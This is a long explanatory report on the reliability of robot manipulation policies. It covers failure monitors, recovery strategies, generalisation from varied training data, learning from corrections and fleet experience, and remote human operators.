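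Their answers also need to be consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked each question four times. On average, these five models answered every variant correctly on every try for only 85.8% of the sets.

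A robot monitor faces a similar test because it has to judge many images in a row. If a model judges 97% of images correctly and checks one each second, it has about a 53% chance of making at least one mistake in a 25-second attempt, assuming its errors are independent. Engineers could remove many random errors by requiring several alarms in a row before the robot stops. But Kelly and colleagues found that roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and repeating those questions wouldn't help.

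About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden objects were also a recurring problem, and a gripper often hides the object it is holding. Giving the models more time to reason did little to improve their vision. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-based questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

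*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) identifies another error that matters for grasping, in which models mistake overlap in a flat image for alignment in three dimensions. A gripper several centimetres in front of a jar can look as if it is around the jar. In 387 tasks, running the models as agents that could work in several steps reduced errors about size, distance or fit from 137 to 105, but overlap errors only fell from 102 to 101.

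Neither test used a working robot. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates they report are probably higher than a monitor's would be in a tidy warehouse. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right on 90% of the visual sets. But even a monitor that is wrong in one of every hundred checks would give six wrong answers an hour at the picking cell if it checked each pick once. A second camera or a set of scales could help check whether the right item has arrived.

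### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the robot can still do something about the problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested whether it could by saving the simulation's state throughout each attempt and restarting many times from each saved point. They called a point recoverable if the robot had at least about an even chance of finishing the task from there.

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 attempts. Only 14 of them had a point from which the robot could recover by carrying on. The researchers then added a scripted response in which the arm pauses, puts down anything it seems to be holding, backs away and tries again. When the robot could either carry on or use this response, 34 of the 66 attempts had a recoverable point.

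In the 14 attempts that the robot could have rescued by carrying on, the last point at which it could recover was typically around step 44, long before the movement monitor's average alarm at step 133. The scripted response extended that point to around step 64 in the attempts where it could help. But for one deliberately weakened policy, the scripted response reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

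A robot may therefore do better if it can choose between responses. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to manage an existing policy in simulation. The network checks whether the arm is moving as commanded and whether the attempt resembles earlier successes at the same stage. It then chooses one of four actions:

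- **Execute:** carry on with the policy's movements.
- **Retry:** go back to a good position from the last 15 steps and try again.
- **Repair:** go back further, to a position where the gripper wasn't touching anything.
- **Reset:** start the whole task again.

The researchers disturbed each attempt once by replacing five steps of the arm's movements with random ones. On the longest LIBERO tasks, the manager raised π0.5's success rate from 40.2% to 87.2% with these disturbances, but only from 92.4% to 95.2% without them. Attempts that needed a reset counted as failures. Successful attempts with π0.5 took about 5% longer.

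These are large gains, but the disturbance suited the method. A sudden jolt leaves the task unchanged, so going back to an earlier position solves much of the problem. The manager doesn't use camera images, so it might not detect a torn bag or a wrong product that looks similar. It also opens the gripper while moving back, so the robot could drop a glass it was carrying. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limited ability to recover from severe problems and out-of-distribution situations, and they haven't yet tested it on a real robot.

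Retrying also won't help if the camera image stays blurred. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) instead use a method called SALT to adjust the policy during the task. A policy often plans more movements than the robot carries out before looking again, so if fog suddenly covers the camera, the robot still has the unused part of a plan made when the view was clear. SALT adjusts the policy so that its new plan agrees with the old one, and repeats this as the task continues. It uses a measure of how much the image has changed to determine when to start.

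The researchers tested SALT with blur and fog that appeared partway through simulated tasks. It raised the average success rate from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for GR00T N1.7. On a real robot, where completed steps earned partial credit, the average score rose from 0.49 to 0.61 out of 1. When the researchers switched off the lights during a stacking task, no method made meaningful progress.

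SALT made almost no difference when the blur was present from the start, because the robot had no plan made from a clear view. SALT also depends on the old plan still being right. If the image changes because a cook has taken the bowl, the old plan would send the arm to an empty spot.

To choose between retrying, replanning and adapting, the robot has to know what kind of problem it has. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a detector that also names the type of failure. On a real robot, its three versions named the right type 54% to 57% of the time for tasks in their training data, but only 13% to 22% for new tasks, where random guessing would score 20%. On an unfamiliar task, the robot may therefore have to stop and ask a person for help, even if it knows a movement that would solve the problem.

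## Does broader training prepare robots for the unfamiliar?

A robot that has opened many drawers and picked up many vegetables might be able to load an air fryer without being shown how, because its training data might cover every movement in the task. Researchers call this *compositional generalisation*, the ability to combine familiar skills in new ways. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which announces a VLA of that name, compares it with a language model that can translate into French and write in the data format JSON, and so can produce a French translation in JSON.

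If robots could reliably combine skills they had practised to handle new situations, engineers wouldn't have to record demonstrations of every unusual event. They would need only demonstrations varied enough to cover the skills that most unusual events require. For example, a robot that had peeled labels off boxes and held bags steady might be able to free a carton stuck to a bag of coffee.

### Variety matters more than repetition

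Suppose a team has time to record 1,600 demonstrations of someone pouring water. It could record them all in one kitchen with one bottle, or 50 in each of 32 kitchens, with a different bottle in each kitchen. In a single kitchen, more repetitions won't stop the policy from learning shortcuts, such as relying on the colour of the worktop.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested whether more varied training helps robots handle new objects and places. The researchers used hand-held grippers to record people pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In one experiment, they recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects, trained policies on different numbers of those objects, and tested them on eight new ones. Policies trained on eight objects earned more than 80% of the available points, and those trained on all 32 earned more than 90%.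 With all 32 objects, pouring policies trained on an eighth of the demonstrations did almost as well as those trained on the full set. New places were harder than new objects, but more varied training helped with those too.

The researchers then tried the 32-place data-collection method on two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places with new objects.

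Each of these policies did only one task, and the new objects were always of a familiar kind. The returns also diminish, because performance roughly follows a power law. Suppose performance rises from 80% with eight objects to 90% with 32, which halves the shortfall from 100%. If the shortfall halved again each time the number of objects quadrupled, reaching 99.9% would take about 320,000 objects. The pattern may not hold that far, but it shows why a policy can reach 90% after an afternoon's work and still be far from 99.9%.

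### A hundred homes

*π0.5* (2025) applied the same idea to household robots. The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, then tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that weren't in the data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed. Every version received the same number of distinct training samples, which separated the effect of variety from that of quantity. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations.

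When trained on data from 104 locations, the model did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes. Its remaining failures were therefore probably not due mainly to unfamiliar surroundings, and data from more homes might not prevent many of them.

Performance was much worse without the data from other robots, other tasks and the web, even for a model trained in the test homes. The robots also had more trouble with new kinds of object than with new examples of familiar kinds, and leaving out the web data widened that gap. Captioned photographs can at least teach a robot what a colander looks like, even if it has never handled one.

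The team also tested the robots in three real homes, with ten trials of each task, and the results were similar to those in the mock homes. However, these scores measure the share of steps completed, so a robot that left half the dishes on the worktop would still score around 50%.

### Toyota's comparison

The Toyota Research Institute tested the benefit of broad training more rigorously in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of robot data, including its own staff's recordings of more than 500 tasks. It then fine-tuned copies of this *pretrained* policy on single tasks and compared each copy with a policy that had learned only that task. The comparison involved 1,800 runs on real robots and, according to the study's published data, more than 47,000 in simulation. The people running the real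 robots didn't know which policy they were testing.

The table shows results for 16 simulated tasks that were in the broad training data. A policy counts as better or worse only if the difference was statistically significant.

| Fine-tuned pretrained policy, compared with single-task policy | Ordinary conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 3 tasks | 10 tasks |
| No clear difference | 12 tasks | 5 tasks |
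| Worse | 1 task | 1 task |

Broad training therefore helped most when conditions changed, as the hypothesis predicts. The evidence from real robots is less clear. The pretrained policy was better in two of three comparisons under ordinary conditions and two of five under changed ones. It also had some odd failures. In 89 of 200 simulated runs where the task was to turn a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position.

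Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task. On five complex simulated tasks, the pretrained policies needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match the single-task ones. When a real robot set a breakfast table, a pretrained policy given 15% of the demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them. A company could therefore train a robot to handle an edge case with less work, but someone would still have to discover the case and record the right response. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy did no better overall than the single-task ones, although a data-processing error may have lowered its performance.

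The type of extra data also matters. A follow-up, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), compared 89 policies trained on different mixtures. Adding recordings from other kinds of robot and images paired with text made policies better at unfamiliar tasks and conditions. Adding training to predict movements as a series of discrete codes made no significant difference. In simulation, having the policy write out its reasoning before it moved did not help either.

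### How π0.7 learns from bad examples

Varied data usually include clumsy and failed attempts, which an ordinary policy would learn to copy. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by labelling each recording with how well the attempt went. The labels are part of the model's *prompt*, the information it receives along with the camera images.

| Part of the prompt | Example | What it describes |
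|---|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables | The whole job |
| Step | Pick up the peeler | What to do next |
| Speed | 8,000 time steps | How long the job takes |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | How well the robot does it |
| Mistake | False | Whether the robot makes an error in this part |
| Subgoal pictures | The gripper holding the peeler | How the scene should look a few seconds later |

During training, a recording of someone dropping the peeler might have a quality score of 2 and a mistake label of "true". When the robot is in use, engineers always ask for a quality score of 5 and no mistakes. The model can therefore learn from the bad recording without copying it.

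A second model produces the subgoal pictures from the current camera images and the next step, and makes new ones whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. The pictures can show details that are hard to put into words, such as how the gripper should hold a handle. During training, the researchers randomly left out parts of the prompt so that the robot could also work without them.

To test the labels, the researchers sorted recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them. Models trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, while those trained without labels sometimes got worse.

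Another test separated the effect of variety from that of quantity. The researchers trained one model without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth, so both had the same amount of data. The model without the most varied tasks did much worse at short tasks that neither had practised.

π0.7 was also less likely than earlier models to repeat an old task in a familiar scene. In its training data, robots took food from the fridge to the microwave and never the other way. When asked to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6, but only with the subgoal pictures.

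### The air fryer

The team gave a robot a single instruction, "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", although the team had never recorded a robot doing this task. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the task but didn't finish.

A person then talked the robot through the task one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato", and it did much better. It could evidently perform most of the movements but could not work out the right sequence from the single instruction.

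The researchers repeated the coaching several times and used the instructions to train a higher-level model, which chooses the next step based on the scene. With this model in place of the coach, the robot did the task about as well as it had with coaching, and nobody had to steer its arms at any stage.

The wording of instructions can greatly affect whether a robot succeeds. Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, said an early air fryer experiment had a 5% success rate, which rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how it explained the task (BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*). A low score on a new task may therefore reflect a poor explanation as much as a missing skill.

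Coaching could reduce the effort of dealing with unusual events, since talking is easier than steering a robot's two arms and the robot can reuse what it learns. But someone still has to notice the problem, know the solution and be available to explain it.

The air fryer was not completely new to the model either. The team searched the training data and found two recordings of robots pushing an air fryer's basket closed, along with some data from DROID, a public collection that used a different robot arm. Ai and colleagues add that similar appliances appeared in videos of people. None of the robot recordings closely resembled what the robot did with the sweet potato.

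### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots, mostly smaller and lighter ones. On the small robot, people often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the large arms, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suited them better. It had therefore done more than replay the recorded movements.

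For comparison, ten experienced operators each steered the large arms through three attempts without practicing first. They had folded shirts with the small robot but never with the large arms. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 80% for π0.7.

This is a remarkable result for a robot with no folding data of its own, but the operators' score is a weak benchmark. They were using unfamiliar arms that are hard to control precisely, and would probably have improved with practice. They also made only about 30 attempts, so their true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%. The test didn't include the difficult job of untangling the shirts, which all started flat on the table.

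Ai and colleagues report that success rates in their experiments often exceeded 90% for tasks in the training data. The rates were 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

### How new are the new tasks?

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data, it is hard to determine which tasks the model has never seen. A useful skill may appear in the data under another label or as a small part of a different job. They argue that this uncertainty matters little in practice, because they want the model to recombine familiar skills. But it matters for predicting how the robot will handle an event that doesn't closely resemble anything in the data.

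Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, developed a way to measure it. They sort each test into one of three types according to the most similar demonstration:

- **In-distribution:** a demonstration starts from a scene that looks almost the same and contains the right movements.
- **Visual generalisation:** a demonstration contains the right movements, but its scene looks different.
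- **Behavioural generalisation:** no demonstration contains the right movements.

For example, when the task is to put a lemon on a plate, a test with slightly different lighting is still in-distribution. Adding objects to the table makes it a test of visual generalisation, and moving the lemon makes it a test of behavioural generalisation.

Nobody could compare a test with a million demonstrations by hand, so the method uses a VLA's internal activity to find the most similar ones. A vision-language model then compares each of these with the test. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method chose the right type 92.5% of the time for picking and placing objects, 72.8% for unzipping a lunch bag and 55.2% for folding a dress. It often missed subtle differences, such as in the size of the dress.

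The researchers also applied the method to a collection of more than a million demonstrations. They found that some tests people had labelled in-distribution were actually tests of visual generalisation, because there was a person in the background.

By these definitions, the whole task of loading the air fryer probably required behavioural generalisation, while the step of pushing the basket closed may have required only visual generalisation. The method, like the earlier taxonomy it builds on, covers only the start of a task, so it can't classify events that begin partway through.

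Simpler measures of unfamiliarity use distance from the training data. In *RoboWits* (2026), a set of creative problem-solving tests, objects typically started 4.1 cm from the nearest position in the training data. Only 4% of starting positions were outside the trained range, so most of the new positions fell between familiar ones. A tool in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) measures distance from the training data while a shop robot is working, which could help engineers decide what to record next.

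### Simulating rare events

Some events are too rare or expensive to record many times. In a simulator, a robot can drop a thousand bottles without breaking any real ones. Engineers often use *domain randomisation*, varying properties such as friction, weight, lighting and camera position from one run to the next. If the range is wide enough, a real wet bottle may behave like one of the many slippery bottles the policy was trained on.

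This only works for properties that someone has thought to vary, and simulators also reproduce cloth, cables and contact between objects poorly.

Toyota's researchers ran some of the same tasks in simulation and on real robots. Two of them, turning a mug upright and putting a kiwi in the centre of a table, went better on the real robots. For the mug, the simulator's time limit was probably too short, since applying the same limit to the real runs gave a similarly low success rate. The researchers had not explained the kiwi result. Sedlacek and colleagues found a closer match between simulation and reality in their own tests. But neither comparison establishes that practising with a simulated torn bag prepares a robot for a real one, because both test how well a simulator predicts a policy's performance.

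A *learned world model* could avoid some of the programming. It is a neural network, trained largely on video, that predicts how a scene will look next. Engineers could give it a picture of an ordinary bin and have it generate a video of a bag tearing, without programming the physics of plastic. However, video doesn't record force or hidden weight, so the bag might tear in a way that looks right but is physically wrong. Rare events are also likely to be rare in the model's training data. And the video doesn't specify how the robot should move, so engineers would have to work that out separately.

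π0.7's subgoal pictures come from a world model, and they improved shirt folding on the real industrial arms. This suggests that knowledge from images and video can help a robot in an unfamiliar situation. But the researchers had to include generated pictures in π0.7's training so that it could cope with their flaws. Each set of pictures also takes 1.25 seconds to produce on four powerful chips, which is far too slow to help with a slipping jar.

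### Will more data be enough?

The argument for scaling up is that broader training data have kept improving robots' performance. In Toyota's study, each increase in the variety of the pretraining data improved performance when demonstrations of the new task were scarce. Ultra reported in its post for Physical Intelligence that each new model had significantly improved its packing robots, with "no signs of slowing down". Physical Intelligence also reports that robot models become able to learn from videos of people as they scale up, which may make data cheaper.

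Even partial success with unfamiliar events would be valuable. If 1% of the picking cell's 600 picks an hour involve an unusual event, and the robot currently fails at all of them, it fails six times an hour. If broader training let it handle 70% of these events, the middle of π0.7's range for new tasks, it would fail 1.8 times an hour, and its success rate would rise from 99% to 99.7%. To reach 99.9%, it would have to handle 90% of them.

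That calculation assumes the robot never fails at ordinary picks. A success rate just over 90% on familiar tasks would mean nearly 60 failures an hour, many more than the unusual events cause. The comparison is rough because π0.7's tasks, such as making espresso, are harder than most picks. But the *π0.5* control experiment also suggests that many failures remain even after a robot trains in the homes where it will work. More varied training may prevent few of these failures if they come from clumsy grasps or properties the cameras can't detect.

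π0.7's own training suggests that something besides variety is necessary. On folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, it matched or exceeded specialist models that had improved through practice. But its data included recordings of those specialists at work. When Ai and colleagues left out all the recordings of robots working by themselves during tests, π0.7 did significantly worse on every one of these tasks.

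## Can robots learn from their failures at work?

When a laundry robot twists a sleeve, a remote operator can take over the arms, straighten the sleeve and hand back control. The recording shows how to recover from a mistake the robot itself made, which ordinary demonstrations leave out. Engineers can add the recording to the training data, retrain the policy and send the new version to the robot.

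### DAgger and human corrections

This loop goes back to DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues presented at a conference in 2011. The simplest version has five steps:

1. An expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task while the engineers record every situation it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
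3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in a final check.

The expert can also share control in the early rounds, because a poor first policy may lead the robot into situations it would never reach with a better one.

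Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, where an action is a steering angle or a few button presses. Step 3 is much harder with a robot arm, because a person would have to specify the right joint movements for an arm they aren't controlling. Robot researchers therefore often use a variant called HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), in which an operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The operator's movements serve as the right actions.

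Corrections have limits as training data. The operator must notice the mistake in time, and even an expert's corrections vary in quality. Corrections also leave out most of the robot's experience, because it makes many attempts without help.

### How Recap judges each movement

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error, using the outcomes of its attempts to determine which actions to repeat. Finding the action that caused an outcome is the hard part. Physical Intelligence's web page *π*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that struggles to lock a portafilter, the handled basket for ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The mistake may have been gripping it at the wrong angle much earlier.

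The method, called Recap and described in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), deals with this by estimating how well the task is going at every moment. The robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. Engineers then train a second network, the *value function*, to predict from the camera images how many time steps remain until the task is done. They count failed attempts as extremely long ones.

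A movement's *advantage* is the progress it made beyond what the value function had predicted:

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps used

Suppose the value function predicts 5,000 more steps as the robot reaches for the portafilter. If it predicts 4,900 after the robot has spent 50 steps gripping it, the advantage is 5,000 − 4,900 − 50 = 50. If the robot grips it at a bad angle and the prediction rises to 5,600, the advantage is −650, which marks the grip as a mistake even though the failure comes later.

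Recap adds the words "Advantage: positive" to training examples whose advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. It always labels human corrections as positive, on the assumption that the operator was right. The policy trains on all the examples, and engineers prompt it for positive-advantage movements when the robot is working. π0.7's quality labels use a similar idea.

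The table shows the gains from practice for versions of the model that had already learned each task from demonstrations. *Throughput* is the number of successes per hour, so it rises when a robot works faster or fails less often.

| Task | Time limit | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up by about 50%; success rate above 90% |
| Fold button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success rate still below 90% |
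| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success rate above 90% |
| Build, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled; about 90% success at folding and labelling |

These are large gains from modest amounts of practice. Each round of box building, for example, used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human help. But a robot that fails at one box in ten is still far from 99.9% reliable.

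The company's descriptions are less consistent than the measurements. Its web page says the robot made coffee from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, or 18 hours, but the paper gives 13. The page also says that practice more than doubled the success rate for espresso. If failures only halved and success ended above 90%, the earlier rate must have been above 80%, which is too high to double.

Amin and colleagues ran another experiment that is more relevant to edge cases. They laid an orange T-shirt in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without any corrections, the robot folded it properly 97% of the time. Practice can evidently remove a particular failure, but the researchers could recreate this one whenever they liked. A picking cell making 600 picks an hour would need about 23 years of non-stop work to encounter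 a one-in-100,000 event 1,200 times.

Recap also depends on people to label outcomes, reset the scene and sometimes intervene. Wrong labels could teach the robot bad habits, such as clearing away a customer's lunch with the rubbish.

### Practising where the robot fails

As a robot improves, its supervisor has fewer mistakes to correct. At an 80% success rate, 100 attempts provide about 20 corrections. At 99.9%, the supervisor would have to watch 20,000 attempts to collect as many.

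In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of that time by choosing where each attempt starts. They found that one policy succeeded 86% of the time overall, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. It therefore failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and less than 1% of the time elsewhere. If the operator placed objects evenly across the table, three-quarters of the practice would go to positions the robot could already handle.

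In each round of Mulligan, the robot first makes 50 attempts without help. The operator then puts the objects back where the robot failed and uses the remaining attempts for positions as far as possible from any already tried. This balances fixing known failures with looking for new ones.

If the robot drops an object, an operator's correction shows it how to pick the object up again, but not how to avoid dropping it. Therefore, after a serious mistake, the operator resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task from the same starting position. In a task where the robot put a pen in a holder, these extra demonstrations raised the success rate from 14% to 38% in the first round, but no longer made a difference by the second.

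On three real-world tasks, the full method scored 10 to 34 percentage points higher than HG-DAgger. The full method also used a value function to choose among the policy's proposed movements, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the starting positions. When the researchers tested the two parts separately in simulation, choosing the starting positions helped on its own.

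During practice, the robot and its operator together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts. This is encouraging for companies that want robots to do useful work while they learn. But in the hardest task, threading a rope through two clips, the final policy seated only 50% of the clips by itself. The operator also watched every attempt, so this arrangement would save little labour in a warehouse.

Mulligan works best when engineers can describe a difficult situation by an object's position on a table. They could put a bottle back where the robot dropped it, but they may not know that the robot dropped it because the bottle was wet.

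### What a fleet adds

Robots that share their data will meet a rare event sooner than one robot will. The table shows the average wait for such an event in picking cells that make 600 picks an hour without stopping.

| How often the event occurs | One cell | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 picks | 7 days | 100 minutes |
| Once in 10 million picks | 1.9 years | 7 days |
| Once in a billion picks | 190 years | 1.9 years |

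If engineers need 20 examples of an event to teach the right response, a fleet of 100 robots still has to encounter it 20 times. But those failures are spread across the fleet, and every robot benefits from the fix.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested this kind of sharing with up to 96 AGIBOT G2 robots. Its method takes up to three seconds of recording from just before a failure and searches for similar moments in every robot's successful attempts. The policy then trains more often on what the robots did at those moments. People label each attempt and reset the scene, but they don't correct the robots.

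One task was to pack a phone, a charger and several other items into a box. The starting policy, which had already learned from human corrections, succeeded 79.2% of the time. Practice raised this to 86.7% with 16 robots and to 98.3% with 96 robots. People steering the same type of robot succeeded about 75% of the time. The final test had 120 trials, so the robot's true success rate could be from about 94% to 99.5%.

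Practice with a small fleet didn't always help. With eight robots, the policy got worse at packing phones and assembling a stool, possibly because the robots had too few successes to learn from. The benefit of corrections from people levelled off on two tasks and shrank on a third as the fleet grew, perhaps because the operators couldn't keep up.

Each robot practised for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether 96 robots learn more in a day than 16 robots learn in six days.

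A fleet can also practise several jobs at once. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 robots that restocked shelves, made drinks and packed shoes. After four hours, its average score was 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. HG-DAgger and the researchers' version of Recap both scored 0.85. The scores for the longer jobs include partial credit. Some of the researchers work for AGIBOT, which makes the robots.

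There is less evidence from robots working for paying customers. Weave's robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, and remote staff help when the robots get stuck. In a February 2026 post published by Physical Intelligence, Weave compared two versions of π0.6, only one of which had been pretrained with Weave's data included. That version had 42% fewer cases of two or more missed grasps in a row and needed 50% fewer interventions per load.

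Interventions per load is a useful measure because it shows how much work the robot leaves for people. But Weave, like Nomagic, measured its own robots, and it didn't report the number of loads, so a few easy baskets could have affected the result.

### Where shared experience stops helping

Each additional robot contributes less when the tail of rare events is longer. In the heavier-tailed example from earlier, halving the share of unseen events takes 32 times as many picks, so a company would need 32 times as many robots to do it in the same time. Some events will happen only once. Engineers can restage one if they understand what happened, but a recording of a carton falling may not show why it fell.

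Pooling data across sites can also cause conflicts. A supermarket may want a robot to set aside dented tins, while a discount shop sells them. The right movement for the same camera image then depends on the shop, so the policy needs an instruction specifying which shop it is in. Neither the 96-robot experiment nor Mulligan tested this, since all the robots in each task were learning the same job.

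Trial and error is a poor way for robots to learn about dangerous events. A robot can fold a T-shirt badly hundreds of times without hurting anyone, but it can't safely practise spilling hot oil near a cook. Even ordinary failures can be expensive. Yao Maoqing, a partner at AGIBOT, said in July 2026 that a single failure can destroy parts or a whole robot, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*.

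A repair can also damage skills the robot already had, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on five real tasks, one after another. By the end, it could no longer do the second task at all, and its average score was 31.4 out of 100, compared with 86.9 for separate policies trained on one task each.

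Mixing old demonstrations into the new training, known as *replay*, raised the average to 97.2. Storing only 2% of the demonstrations was enough to prevent an average loss on earlier tasks. Recap starts each round of training from the original pretrained model so that unwanted changes don't build up.

However, replay may protect performance only under familiar conditions. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) used replay to train π0 on sequences of simulated tasks. In those conditions, π0 lost almost none of its ability to do old tasks. But when the researchers changed the camera, lighting, layout or other conditions, success on old tasks fell by an average of 16 to 48 percentage points as the robot learned new ones, often dropping to almost zero after one or two more tasks.

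This is a serious problem for robots that have to handle unusual events. A company could update its robots, test them on ordinary orders and find nothing wrong, even though the robots had become much worse at coping with a moved camera. The replayed examples all came from ordinary conditions, so replaying more varied ones might help. Companies would also need to keep a set of unusual situations for testing each update.

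### Does a working fleet give companies a lasting advantage?

*Learning while Deploying* describes a "data flywheel", in which robots at work produce data, the data improve the policy, and the better policy makes it possible to deploy more robots. If this works, a company with thousands of robots could end up with a far better policy than a laboratory with ten.

Such companies may have an advantage because so much data is needed. Yao estimates that the industry needs about 100 million hours of data before robots can follow open-ended instructions and do common tasks with a basic success rate of 70% to 80%. A thousand robots working non-stop would take more than 11 years to record that much, while 10,000 would take about 14 months. But this forecast comes from an executive whose company sells robots, and robots at work aren't the only source of data.

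*Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure is paying people to film themselves doing chores and plans to spend a billion dollars on this over a year. The sixfold improvement in the headline is the company's own claim. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects progress to come from imitation learning on a huge scale, followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Neither approach requires a fleet of working robots.

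Smaller companies can also build on other people's models. Since October 2026, a test version of Physical Intelligence's online service has let outside users upload data and fine-tune its latest models for their own robots.

The best-measured improvements so far didn't depend on customers either. A university team developed Mulligan, and the 96 phone-packing robots were part of an organised experiment with operators standing by. None of these studies compares data from paid work with the same amount of data from staged practice. That comparison would be the most direct test of the companies' claim.

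The clearest advantage of a working fleet is that it exposes problems nobody thought to test for. A laboratory could have tested robots on wet bottles and fresh shipping labels, but the Chinese convenience chain and Ultra learned about these problems only when their robots failed.

Even this advantage is limited to the work customers already trust the robots to do. Records from Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which handle only cardboard boxes, are unlikely to help a robot much with a torn bag of coffee.

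## What can people, fallback systems and redesigned workplaces cover?

If a robot can't yet handle a torn bag of coffee, a company that wants to use it needs another way to deal with torn bags. A person can step in, simpler software can set the bag aside, or the company can keep torn bags out of the robot's way. Each option has drawbacks, and many companies use all three.

### How a remote operator helps

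Suppose a picking robot lifts a bag of coffee with a carton stuck underneath. A remote intervention might go like this:

1. The force sensor in the robot's wrist registers too much weight. The software holds the arm over the bin and sends a request for help.
2. The request waits in a queue until an operator is free. The operator then sees live camera images, the customer's order and the last few seconds of video.
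3. The operator works out that the robot is holding two items and that only the coffee belongs to the order.
4. The operator chooses a programmed action, such as putting both items back and trying another grasp. If none of the actions fits, the operator steers the arm.
5. The operator checks the result and hands back control. The software saves the recording so that engineers can use it for training.

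A remote operator can choose an action for the robot in a few seconds, even over a slow connection. Steering the robot takes longer and needs nearly live images, because an operator who sees the gripper half a second late will tend to overshoot.

The connection can also fail. In *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, Bogle and Corpuz (2026), who work for the humanoid robot company Agility Robotics, treat unreliable Wi-Fi as a basic condition of the job and note that movement makes it worse. They require commands that are safe to send twice. If the connection drops just after an operator sends "open the gripper", the software can safely repeat the command, but repeating "move down 5 cm" could push the gripper into the shelf.

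Bogle and Corpuz rank repairing failures quickly above preventing them. If a robot runs for an hour between stops and then waits six minutes for help, halving the wait raises its working time from 91% to 95%, the same gain as halving the number of stops. A quick response also helps with problems that nobody anticipated.

But a remote operator can act only through the robot's arms, so they can't replace a torn hose or mop up honey. Companies therefore need someone on site too. *Designing for Robot Wranglers*, by Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues (2026), describes how a research team divided this work at a hat shop in Japan, where a robot greeted customers and encouraged them to try on hats. A local worker, usually with no background in robotics, followed a manual of typical faults and stopped the robot if a child ran towards it. A remote expert took over when the manual didn't help, for example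 when a sensor cable came loose.

### How many robots can one person look after?

If each robot needs help six times an hour and each intervention takes a minute, ten robots take up an operator's entire hour. One operator could therefore serve at most ten robots, and only if each request arrived just as the previous one ended.

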